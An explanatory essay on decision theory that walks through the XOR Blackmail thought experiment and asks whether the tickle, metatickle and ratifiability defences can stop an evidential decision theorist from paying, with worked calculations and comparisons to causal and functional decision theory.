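# Can the tickle and metatickle defences keep evidential decision theory from paying in XOR Blackmail?

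## What is XOR Blackmail, and why does evidential decision theory pay?

XOR Blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the branch of philosophy about how someone should choose, given what she believes and wants. A predictor sends a homeowner a letter that makes paying $1,000 excellent news about her house, although paying does nothing to the house. Evidential decision theory, one of the leading theories of rational choice, recommends paying, and several of its critics think this alone is reason to reject it.

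An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Roughly, she does whatever she would be happiest to learn that she had done. EDT's main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer theory from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An FDT agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that output. If somebody has predicted her act by working out what her procedure will yield, FDT treats the prediction as depending on the output, even though the prediction came first. The three theories agree wherever an act is evidence only for things it causes. This condition fails when there is a predictor,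 because the act is then also evidence for a prediction it didn't cause.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, offer FDT as a cure for counterexamples to both older theories, and XOR Blackmail is their counterexample to EDT. They set it out in the draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* as follows. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She does not know whether the rumour is true. A greedy and accurate predictor with a strong reputation for honesty has found out, and writes to her that the letter comes if and only if exactly one of these two conditions holds:

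- (i) the house has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- (ii) the house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor then works out what she would do if she received the letter, and sends it only if the stated rule allows. The name includes "XOR", short for "exclusive or", because when the letter comes, she either pays or has termites, but not both.

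The name has stuck, although Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who developed FDT with Nate Soares, objects to the word "blackmail" because the case is not what people normally mean by it. He has a point, since the predictor makes no threat, did not put the termites there, and won't add or remove any whatever she does.

If the predictor never errs, what can happen depends on which kind of agent she is:

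| | She would pay on getting the letter | She would refuse on getting the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Termites, letter | Cannot happen | Happens: she loses $1,000,000 |
| Termites, no letter | Happens: she loses $1,000,000 | Cannot happen |
| No termites, letter | Happens: she loses $1,000 | Cannot happen |
| No termites, no letter | Cannot happen | Happens: she loses nothing |

### Why an EDT agent pays

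For an act *a*, the EDT formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* amounts to

U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

The sum is over the possible states of the world *s*. P(s | a) is the agent's probability for state *s* given that she performs act *a*, and u(a, s) is how good it is to perform *a* in *s*. Her probabilities already reflect everything she has learned, including that the letter arrived.

With the letter on the table, only two cells of the table are left that contain both a letter and a possible outcome. If she pays, she is in the one without termites; if she refuses, she is in the one with them. So:

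- U(pay) = 0 × (−$1,001,000) + 1 × (−$1,000) = −$1,000
- U(refuse) = 1 × (−$1,000,000) + 0 × $0 = −$1,000,000

By EDT's calculation, paying is $999,000 better than refusing, so the EDT agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) conclude in *Functional Decision Theory* that anyone who can predict an EDT agent well enough can reliably extract money from her by presenting her with carefully constructed good news.

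XOR Blackmail doesn't require a perfect predictor. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, Soares says that the problem survives with 99% accuracy, and probably even with 51% if termites cost enough more than the payment. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike, with or without termites. By Bayes' rule, a payer who receives the letter has termites with a probability of about 0.0001, and a refuser who receives it has them with a probability of 0.5. An EDT agent therefore values paying at about −$1,100 and refusing at −$500,000, so she pays. At 51% accuracy, the two probabilities differ by only about 0.0008. That difference is worth about $790 to her, less than the $1,000 payment, so she refuses. If the damage were $1.3 million instead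 of $1 million, she would pay.

### Two reasons to refuse

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. A CDT agent compares her acts by what they would cause. Her choice can't affect whether the house has termites, so she evaluates both acts using the same probability of termites, *p*, that she has after reading the letter. Refusing is worth −$1,000,000 × *p* and paying is worth $1,000 less, so refusing is better whatever *p* is.

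The FDT agent also holds the termites fixed, but she lets the letter vary. She compares what would happen if her decision procedure, given such a letter, yielded "pay" with what would happen if it yielded "refuse". The predictor consults that procedure before deciding whether to send a letter, so its output affects when letters come but not whether her house has termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a CDT agent, Carl, and an FDT agent, Fiona, who each have termites, have received the letter and have refused to pay. Carl says that if he had paid, he would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer, which would mean that the infallible predictor had made a mistake. Fiona says that if she had paid, the letter would not have come. Yudkowsky and Soares think Carl's answer is a symptom of what goes wrong with CDT in other problems, though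 here it loses him no money.

Fiona's reason is easiest to see by comparing the two policies before any letter arrives. If the chance of termites is 1%, someone who would pay loses $1,000,000 in the 1% of cases with termites, when no letter comes, and $1,000 in the other 99%, when one does. Her expected result is −$10,000 − $990 = −$10,990. Someone who would refuse also loses $1,000,000 in the 1% of cases with termites but loses nothing otherwise, so her expected result is −$10,000. The policy of paying therefore costs an extra $990 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely.

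At a 1% chance of termites, the FDT calculation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the payer −$11,000 instead of −$10,990. It subtracts $1,000 in every case, including the one where she has termites, gets no letter and so has nothing to pay. Refusing does better on either figure, but the difference matters a little to the argument, because the two policies do equally badly with termites and the payer does worse only when her house is sound.

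### Managing the news

The obvious reply for a defender of EDT is that the homeowner already has the letter, so she is no longer choosing a policy. The commenter jacob_cannell makes this argument in *paper fdt in an evolutionary environment*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. He argues that the letter rules out two of the four worlds, leaving one where the house has termites and she does not pay, and one where it has none and she does. Everyone who gets the letter and pays is free of termites, so he concludes that paying is clearly right. He grants that committing to refuse would be better before any letter arrives, and adds that an EDT agent would also make that commitment if she had the chance. In his view, the right act depends on when one evaluates it, and someone who never made the commitment should pay. The anonymous correspondent in the MIRI exchange had a similar intuition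 that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying looks best once a letter is certain to come.

Nobody disputes the conditional probabilities, only how they should be used. Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 1% of the houses in each group have termites. Among the payers, 9,900 get letters, and none of those has termites. Among the refusers, 100 get letters, and all of them have termites. If we compare only the people who get letters, paying seems to protect against termites. But paying changes who gets letters, and each group still has exactly 100 houses with termites. The comparison leaves out the payers with termites because the predictor never wrote to them. The payers who did get letters have handed over $9.9 million in total.

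jacob_cannell objects that perfect prediction is roughly equivalent to time travel, so a later decision can already have affected the past. Another participant in the thread accepts much of this but still refuses to pay, because the agent influences only the prediction, and the predictor merely looked to see whether there were termites. This seems right, since even a homeowner with some control over the prediction would have no control over the termites, which were there or not before the predictor got involved.

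Soares's own answer to his correspondent is more demanding. He wants the agent who holds the letter to reason as though she did not yet know it had come, comparing the full range of outcomes from paying with the full range from refusing. Many people will balk at ignoring a letter they can see, but they can refuse to pay without doing so, because the CDT agent takes full account of the letter and still keeps her money. A defender of EDT has to maintain that a correlation gives an agent a reason to act even where nothing she cares about depends on the act, either causally or in FDT's wider sense.

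David Lewis made this complaint about EDT in 1981, when he accused it of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, make the charge precise. They divide the facts into those causally downstream of the act and all the rest. To evaluate an act, a CDT agent uses the unconditional probabilities of the rest, while an EDT agent uses their probabilities conditional on the act. Whether there are termites is not downstream of paying, and the whole $999,000 advantage of paying comes from letting the probability of termites be 1 if the agent refuses and 0 if she pays. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that EDT's method is appealing, because someone who wants to know how well she will do if she pays should surely consider only worlds in which she pays.

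Lewis made his charge against EDT using Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if the agent was going to take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. EDT and FDT agents both take only the closed box, but FDT agents don't do so because it would be good news. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore think the puzzle cannot establish Lewis's charge. XOR Blackmail is a better test because only EDT agents pay, while agents who follow causal decision theory or FDT refuse.

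Isaacs and Levinstein nonetheless prefer their own case, which has no exotic predictor. Captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner. In each of two rounds, a light in his cell shows red with 90% probability if he will be tortured and 10% if he won't. The captors wipe his memory between rounds. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that the light is red in any later round, and he is certain that he chooses the same way each time. If he pays, the light he sees may be red because he paid in the earlier round, so it is weaker evidence of torture, and EDT recommends paying. This calculation depends on disputed views about how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in, as they acknowledge. The termite letter requires an exotic predictor but doesn't depend on those views.

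In the comments on Benya_Fallenstein (2014), *Exploiting EDT*, an early post on the problem, abramdemski points out that an EDT agent who knew of the scheme in advance would send the predictor's emails to spam and block the calls. This is correct on the figures above. Before any letter, she expects to lose $10,990 if one can reach her and $10,000 if none can, so she would give up to $990 for a good filter. But once a letter gets through, she pays the predictor. Fallenstein agreed, and took this as a sign that EDT is unstable, since the agent would choose to handicap her later self. Fallenstein added that CDT agents do something similar, since before the prediction in Newcomb's problem they would pay for a potion that left them unable to lift more than one box. So wanting to restrict one's later choices does not by itself count against EDT more than against CDT, but paying once the letter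 arrives does.

### Where the case came from

The first version of the problem involved a stock-market scandal rather than termites. The MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein, who posted it under the forum name Benya_Fallenstein, credits the idea jointly to Soares. An EDT agent has invested in a company and sees a 0.4% risk of a scandal there, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can read the agent's source code finds out whether there is a scandal, predicts how the agent will respond, and demands $100 million under the same either-or rule. The agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But before the message arrives, an agent that would refuse expects to lose $600,000 and one that would pay expects to lose about $100.2 million, so paying is a far more expensive mistake here than in the termite story.

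Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, kept those figures and named the case "Evidential Blackmail". The house and the letter first appeared in 2017, in both the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares and a workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the *Journal of Philosophy* accepted a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2019. In the draft's abstract, EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples", which became just "counterexamples" in the abstract that Levinstein and Soares published in May 2020.

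Fallenstein wanted a new case because the standard one, the smoking lesion problem, looked weak. In that problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and an EDT agent supposedly gives up smoking, though it is harmless, to avoid evidence that it has the lesion. Fallenstein thought that an AI system that knew its own goals would already have that evidence and would smoke. The termite letter was meant to prevent this kind of escape, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it does, and that their EDT agent pays even with perfect knowledge of herself.

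## What are the tickle and metatickle defences?

Fallenstein wanted to block what philosophers call the tickle defence. According to this defence, an agent who knows her own desires and beliefs learns nothing further from her act, so EDT recommends the same acts as CDT. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the argument most fully. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he agrees with EDT's critics about which acts are right but denies that EDT recommends the wrong ones.

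### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. CDT recommends smoking, since abstaining doesn't prevent cancer, while EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. Of those 200, 180 feel a desire to smoke, compared with 80 of the other 800. Among people who feel the desire, 80% smoke, and among people who don't feel it, 10% smoke. Both rates are the same for people with and without the lesion.

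| | Smokers | Of these, with lesion | Abstainers | Of these, with lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the desire | 208 | 144 (69%) | 52 | 36 (69%) |
| Don't feel it | 74 | 2 (3%) | 666 | 18 (3%) |
| Everyone | 282 | 146 (52%) | 718 | 54 (8%) |

Suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, that cancer has a utility of −1,000, and that smoking adds 10. An agent who knows only the bottom row values smoking at about −508 and abstaining at about −75, so by EDT she should abstain. If she then notices that she wants to smoke, her probability of having the lesion rises from 20% to 69%, and it stays at 69% whether or not she smokes. She now values smoking at about −682 and abstaining at about −692, so she smokes.

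The desire is the "tickle", and it screens off the act from the lesion. In general, R screens off act A from state T when

P(T | A, R) = P(T | R)

Here, that gives P(lesion | desire, smoke) = P(lesion | desire, abstain). Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, derives this from the fact that, among people who feel the desire, those with the lesion smoke exactly as often as those without it. Independence is symmetrical, so among these people, smoking doesn't change the probability of having the lesion.

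The argument assumes that the common cause influences the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she knows what these are. If the lesion also weakened the resolve of people who had decided to abstain, then among people who felt the desire, smokers would have the lesion more often than abstainers, and smoking would again be evidence of the lesion. Eells thought that a rational person acts on her evaluation of the options, so a cause can make her smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best. Khan reports that Eells also discounted causes that change her decision rule, because he thought the training and genetic make-up behind her rationality would overwhelm them. That may be true of real lesions, but a thought experiment can stipulate otherwise.

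Eells at first also assumed that the lesion accounts for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer. In *Common causes and decision theory* (1986), Eells and Sober dropped this assumption and argued that the defence depends on claims about rational deliberation, not about the nature of causality.

### Newcomb's problem and the metatickle defence

Noticing a desire is less help in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. The closed box already holds $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on which choice the predictor expected, so the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking the closed one alone. Two-boxing is therefore the dominant act, meaning that it does better in every state of the world. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, EDT favours one box by a wide margin, as Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision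 Theory*, calculates:

- V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- V(both boxes) = 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

One-boxers and two-boxers both want money, so an agent can't tell which she is by noticing that she wants it. Huttegger imagines a literal tickle that she feels in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she knew whether she felt it, she would learn nothing more from her choice about whether the million is there. Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Something about her must influence both the prediction and her choice. If it influences her choice only through her beliefs and desires, then once she knows these, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice.

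She gets this knowledge by deliberating. As Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes the process, she calculates expected utilities, inclines towards an act, takes that inclination into account, calculates again, and continues until nothing changes. With some invented probabilities for the later steps, it might go like this:

1. She starts with a 0.9 probability of the million if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. One-boxing is ahead by $799,000.
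2. She notices that she favours one box. A good predictor would probably have foreseen this, so she now thinks the million is likely to be there even if she changes her mind. Her probabilities become 0.95 and 0.85, and one-boxing is ahead by $99,000.
3. She takes account of her new beliefs in turn, and her probabilities become 0.9505 and 0.95. Two-boxing is now ahead by $500.

Two-boxing has the higher expected value once the gap between the two probabilities falls below 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. Her new leaning towards both boxes is evidence that the million isn't there, but she already has that evidence and can't undo it by taking one box. Eells expected the gap to disappear by the end of deliberation. An EDT agent would then use the same probability of a full box for both acts, as a CDT agent does, and would take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

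### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, also thought that an agent should choose in the light of what she will believe when she has finished deliberating. He turned this into a test that she can apply beforehand. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the assumption that she has finally decided on it. In symbols, *a* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *b*,

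V(a | decided on a) ≥ V(b | decided on a)

Jeffrey proposed that agents should make ratifiable decisions, or "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". Sobel points out that this revises EDT, whereas the metatickle defence leaves the theory unchanged. Eells's agent still maximises expected utility, and deliberation changes only what she knows. Jeffrey's agent follows a different rule, which requires her only to suppose that she has decided.

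Suppose she has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor foresees decisions with 90% accuracy. The million is there with probability 0.9 whether or not she carries out her decision, so taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both boxes, the probability is 0.1, so taking both is worth $101,000 and taking one is worth $100,000. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable.

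This works only if a slip between decision and act reveals nothing about the prediction. Jeffrey gave up the proposal because of a prisoner's dilemma, suggested by Bas van Fraassen, in which slips do reveal something. Two prisoners get four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Each expects the other to decide as she does, and whatever might stop her from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. Assuming she has decided to confess, she expects four years if she confesses and one year if something stops her. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable, although it is dominant and Jeffrey was sure it was right. Sobel thinks the story is far-fetched, because a change of mind doesn't count as a slip and a stroke is unlikely to hit both prisoners at once. The case is still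 possible, and what a slip would reveal also matters when Abram Demski applies ratifiability to XOR Blackmail.

### Imperfect agents and unfinished deliberation

David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But in a passage Huttegger quotes, Lewis objected that decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong these are. A smoker who can't tell whether she has the desire must use the bottom row of the table, so she abstains. Sobel notes that Eells himself thought it desirable for a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents.

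Huttegger replies that every decision theory idealises. A CDT agent, for example, has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which she may also be unable to do. On this view, we should compare the best versions of the two theories. This is a fair answer to the complaint that real people don't know themselves well enough, but it doesn't help with a problem where, by stipulation, a cause bypasses the agent's desires.

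Brian Skyrms found a difficulty that affects even an ideal agent. In the model that Huttegger takes from Skyrms's work of the 1980s, the agent becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. Her choice is strong evidence about the million while she is undecided, but this evidence disappears as she becomes certain of either act. For example, let *p* be her probability of taking both boxes, and let the probability of the million be higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing by 3.2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5 the difference is 0.8, so one-boxing looks far better and *p* falls. When *p* reaches about 0.03%, the difference is 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If *p* fell any further, two-boxing would look better and *p* would rise again. So she stays there, almost sure that she will take one box but "never free of those nagging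 Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. She would end up certain to take both only if she started out more than 99.97% sure that she would.

Eells answered in 1984 that an agent who feels some urgency to act will avoid such states of indecision. Huttegger objects that urgency is not among the preferences that enter an EDT calculation, so Eells was really proposing a new theory. It is also unclear why an agent in a hurry would choose two boxes when she was already almost sure of choosing one.

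Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, proved that no reasonable model of deliberation makes EDT and CDT agree in every problem. A reasonable model must be coherent, meaning that nobody can exploit the agent's changing beliefs with a set of bets that is sure to lose her money, and her probabilities for states given acts must change continuously. The proof uses a "nice demon" who predicts which of two acts she will choose and arranges a reward for that act, 1 unit for the first or 2 for the second. She is certain that the demon is right, so she gives zero probability to choosing one act when he has predicted the other. Deliberation can't raise that probability, because a bettor who knew it would rise could buy a bet on the mismatch from her for nothing and sell it back at a profit. For EDT, the acts therefore stay worth 1 and 2 however well she knows herself. But if she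 becomes certain that she will choose the first act, CDT values the second at 0, because the demon has prepared for the first. Self-knowledge can weaken the evidence that an act provides only if the agent leaves some chance that act and prediction will differ.

### When no act is dominant

Sobel argues that EDT and CDT can disagree even when deliberation removes all the misleading evidence. In his Popcorn Problem, a cinemagoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She believes that the screen flashes an advertisement, too quickly for her to notice, when and only when there is popcorn. She is also almost certain that she will go to the lobby only if the advertisement influences her. Going would therefore be a near-certain sign of popcorn, so EDT recommends it. She notices that she is inclined to go, which makes her more confident that there is popcorn, and so more inclined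 to go. By the time her act provides no further evidence, she is nearly sure that there is popcorn. A CDT agent with the same initial beliefs would stay in her seat.

Sobel notes that the story works equally well with a manager who predicts what customers will do and stocks popcorn accordingly. In that version, she doesn't have to treat an inclination that came from her own calculation as a sign of a hidden advertisement, which may seem odd. Sobel thinks ratifiability also gives the wrong answer. If she had decided to stay and then found herself going anyway, she would suspect that the screen had shown a hidden advertisement, so staying isn't ratifiable, while going is. Eells later denied that the Popcorn Problem was a genuine counterexample.

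The disagreement arises because neither act is dominant. Going is better if there is popcorn and staying is better if there isn't, so the answer depends on how likely she thinks popcorn is when she stops deliberating. A dominant act is best at any probability, so EDT must recommend it once the act and the state are independent. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, finds it plausible that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles face no Newcomb problems that divide the two theories, but maintains that some problems without a dominant act still do.

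### Huttegger's model and Khan's limit

Skyrms's agent stops deliberating when the two acts look equally good, even though her choice would still be evidence about what is in the closed box. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop there. In his model, the gap between her probability of the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing closes as she learns about herself, whether or not she is close to a decision, and then stays closed. She may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but once the gap falls below 0.001 she starts to lean towards two-boxing, and she ends up certain to take both boxes. Skyrms's state of indecision is fragile in this model, because even a slight further narrowing of the gap makes two-boxing better.

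However, Huttegger assumes that the gap closes. He accepts that it might stay open if the predictor knew more about how she makes decisions than she could discover by reflection, and that she might then take one box. He says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects her choice. Even in this uncomfortable position, she still has to choose, and EDT may still recommend taking one box, which is the answer Eells wanted to avoid.

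Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, an unstable problem with no dominant act. Death will come for a woman tomorrow in whichever city he has predicted she will be in. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 units, and fleeing subtracts 1. Once she favours either city, she expects Death to be there, so if she follows CDT, she wants to be in the other.

Let *s* be her probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and *f* her probability that he is there if she flees. EDT values staying at 10*s* and fleeing at 9 − 10*f*, so she is indifferent when *s* + *f* = 0.9. Khan supposes that the two probabilities move toward each other by equal amounts, which seems natural and leaves their sum unchanged. Her starting probabilities then determine what she does. If *s* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.99, both end at 0.5, and she stays, since staying is worth 5 and fleeing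 4. If Death is less reliable about people who flee and *f* is 0.85, both end at 0.43, and she flees, since fleeing is worth 4.7 and staying 4.3. The version of CDT that Khan uses for comparison recommends choosing at random, with a slightly less than even chance of fleeing. An EDT agent would reach that mixture only if her probabilities and her inclinations changed at exactly the right relative speeds.

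Khan shows that the defence works more easily in Newcomb's problem, because whether the agent is indifferent depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not on their sum. Any process that eliminates this difference must take it below 0.001, whatever path it follows. Refusing to pay is dominant in XOR Blackmail, so an EDT agent would refuse there too if self-knowledge could eliminate the difference.

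## Does self-knowledge help if the letter is certain to be true?

Fallenstein thought the smoking lesion problem was a weak objection to EDT, because an AI would know its own goals. Even Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. They point out that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be a sign of the lesion. The problem arises only if the agent lives among people who decide differently and knows neither this nor her own desires.

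XOR Blackmail doesn't depend on the homeowner lacking self-knowledge. Paying is a sign of a sound house because the predictor applies a rule to this particular homeowner, and she knows the rule. Soares and Fallenstein therefore presented their stock-market version as a scenario to which Eells's defence does not apply. In a footnote to the draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares call the termite version "immune" to the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratification doesn't stop the EDT agent from paying either, because she pays even if she knows that she is going to pay. These claims are correct as long as she is certain that the letter is true and thinks there is some chance that she will pay.

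### Why nothing she learns about herself can help

Let T be the proposition that the house has termites, and let L be the information that the letter has arrived and is true. By the predictor's rule,

P(T | pay, L) = 0 and P(T | refuse, L) = 1

Now suppose she learns R, which can be anything about herself: that she is terrified of termites, that she has never given in to a demand for money, or that she is currently inclined to refuse. If R leaves both acts possible, then

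P(T | pay, L, R) = 0 and P(T | refuse, L, R) = 1

because further information cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. R would screen off the act only if these two probabilities were equal, so no such R can do it.

Self-knowledge can still change how worried the agent is. Once she has the letter, she has termites if and only if she is going to refuse, so her probability of termites equals her probability of refusing. If she discovers that she is 90% likely to refuse, she becomes 90% sure that she has termites. But EDT compares the acts using the probability of termites conditional on each act, and those probabilities haven't changed. Paying is still worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000.

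Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, shows that an announcement certain to be true can also keep the smoking lesion a problem for evidential decision theory when the agent knows her own desires. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells her that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't smoke. In the earlier example, noticing a desire to smoke raised her probability of having the lesion to 69%, whether or not she then smoked. After the announcement, the probability is 100% if she smokes and 0% if she abstains. With cancer at −1,000 and the pleasure of smoking at 10, smoking is worth −990 and abstaining 0, so she abstains however well she knows her own desires.

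The proof also covers Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, since the million is then certain to be there if she takes one box and certain not to be if she takes both. Eells's defence could work in the earlier example only because the predictor was right just 90% of the time. So the termite letter isn't the only case that resists the defence, but it is a better counterexample to EDT because refusing to pay is much less controversial than taking both boxes. Many people think that one-boxing against an infallible predictor is right, and they wouldn't count it against EDT that self-knowledge fails to prevent it.

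### Two tests of ratifiability

To apply Jeffrey's test, the homeowner supposes that she has made a final decision and checks whether the act she chose still looks best. Her decision is one more fact about herself, so the proof applies to it too. If she has decided to pay but something makes her refuse, the letter is still true, so she has termites. Paying is therefore ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse but a slip makes her pay, she has no termites and loses only $1,000. Refusing, the act the test was supposed to support, is therefore not ratifiable.

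The test favoured two-boxing in Newcomb's problem because a slip between decision and act revealed nothing about the prediction. In XOR Blackmail, a slip does reveal whether she has termites, because the letter concerns what she actually does, even by accident.

A causal version of the test gives the opposite answer. She again supposes that she has decided on an act, but she then holds the probability of termites fixed and asks what each act would cause. If she is practically certain to carry out her decision, the two versions compare as follows:

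| She has decided to | Evidential test: pay | Evidential test: refuse | Causal test: pay | Causal test: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Refuse | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |

In the causal columns, refusing is $1,000 better on both rows, so refusing is ratifiable and paying is not. *Egan and Agents* proposes a similar addition to EDT, in which the agent holds fixed, as a hypothesis, some feature that matters to her evaluation and is correlated with her acts but causally independent of them. Whether the house has termites is such a feature.

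An evidentialist who adopts such a test gives up one of the main attractions of her theory, that it doesn't mention causes. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, counts this among EDT's advantages. Probabilistic independence has a simple definition, while many philosophers think causal influence is ill-defined, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. To use the causal test, the homeowner must already know that paying has no effect on termites. A CDT agent with that knowledge refuses to pay without needing a ratifiability test.

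She would also have to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because only two-boxing passes the causal test. Eells would welcome this result, but an evidentialist who thinks that one-boxing is right would not. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city passes, because deciding on either one makes the other look safer. Isaacs and Levinstein distrust ratifiability requirements because they sometimes forbid every act. Refusing does pass in the case of the termite letter, but the evidentialist has a different problem there, because she gets the right answer by relying on her opponent's premise.

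### The argument under "Exploiting EDT"

Abram Demski, who comments as abramdemski, tried to apply the tickle defence in the replies to *Exploiting EDT*. In that version, a researcher who can read an AI's source code demands $100 million, and the bad news is a scandal instead of termites. Demski's argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the usual argument for paying is correct. The AI can then work out that it is the type of agent that pays, and that the researcher must have predicted this.
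2. Since it already knows the prediction, it learns nothing more about it from its own act. When it considers refusing, it still thinks that the researcher expected it to pay, and it gives the scandal the same probability as before.
3. Refusing would therefore save $100 million at no cost, so the AI refuses. This contradicts the supposition that it pays.

Demski immediately called this implausible. When the AI considers refusing, it seems more likely to imagine a world in which the first step fails, where the researcher foresaw the refusal and wrote because there was a scandal. This doubt is justified if the researcher predicts perfectly, because the second step requires a world in which the researcher predicts payment but the AI refuses, and the AI has ruled out all such worlds.

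Demski thought the example shows how much depends on the way an EDT agent handles "impossible possible worlds". If a program is going to pay, it is logically impossible for the same program to refuse when it receives the same message. But to compare the two acts, the AI has to evaluate refusing, so it needs some way of reasoning about what else would be true if it refused.

In a second comment, Demski specified the agent more precisely. It assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own source code, and follows what Demski calls the chicken rule. If it can prove which act it will take, it does something else. Otherwise it takes the act with the highest conditional expected utility. The rule is meant to keep the agent from ruling out any option in advance. If it proved that it would pay, it would refuse, and the proof's conclusion would be false.

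This agent can't be sure that it will pay, because the chicken rule might make it refuse. But it is sure that the researcher predicted correctly, so paying is still evidence that there is no scandal, and the agent pays. Demski concludes that the tickle defence fails because of the chicken rule.

The chicken rule is only partly to blame for the agent's paying. An agent without the rule who was 99% sure of paying would also pay, because being nearly certain doesn't change the conditional probabilities. Only complete certainty could make a difference, and the chicken rule prevents it.

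### Giving paying a probability of zero

The probability of termites given that she pays is a fraction:

P(T | pay, L) = P(T and pay | L) / P(pay | L)

If the homeowner is certain that she won't pay, the denominator is zero and the fraction is undefined. In the version of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent doesn't consider acts she gives zero probability. Refusing is therefore the only act the homeowner evaluates, so she refuses.

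Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this would keep her from paying, but they don't think it helps EDT. In their view, someone would first have to work out that refusing is best and then "indoctrinate the agent into believing she'll choose that". Following the philosopher James Joyce, they argue that a theory that depends on such help can't be the correct theory of rational choice.

The complaint is fair, because certainty would also keep an agent from rejecting a foolish choice. Imagine an agent who can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. She can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the point to Wolfgang Spohn, who noted in 1977 that an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own acts can end up doing anything.

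EDT's defenders usually reply that nobody should be completely certain what she will do, because a cosmic ray, for example, might hit her brain as she chooses. Soares and Fallenstein had already argued that this uncertainty makes matters worse. If an agent is nearly certain to choose badly and would choose well only because of a cosmic ray, then choosing well is evidence that a ray has damaged it, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset.

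Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent can again take $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she believes she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would almost certainly mean a ray had hit her, so she values it at about −$900 and takes the $1. Her belief is accurate, since she takes the $100 only when a ray makes her. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because they don't treat their choice as evidence about rays.

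This is an embarrassing result, but the agent has to start from a very odd belief. When a ray strikes one time in a million, she prefers the $1 only if she thinks her chance of deciding on the $100 is below about nine in a million. An agent who is undecided at first will prefer the $100 and become surer of taking it as she deliberates. Eells could reasonably say that his defence was never meant for someone who begins almost certain that she will make the wrong choice.

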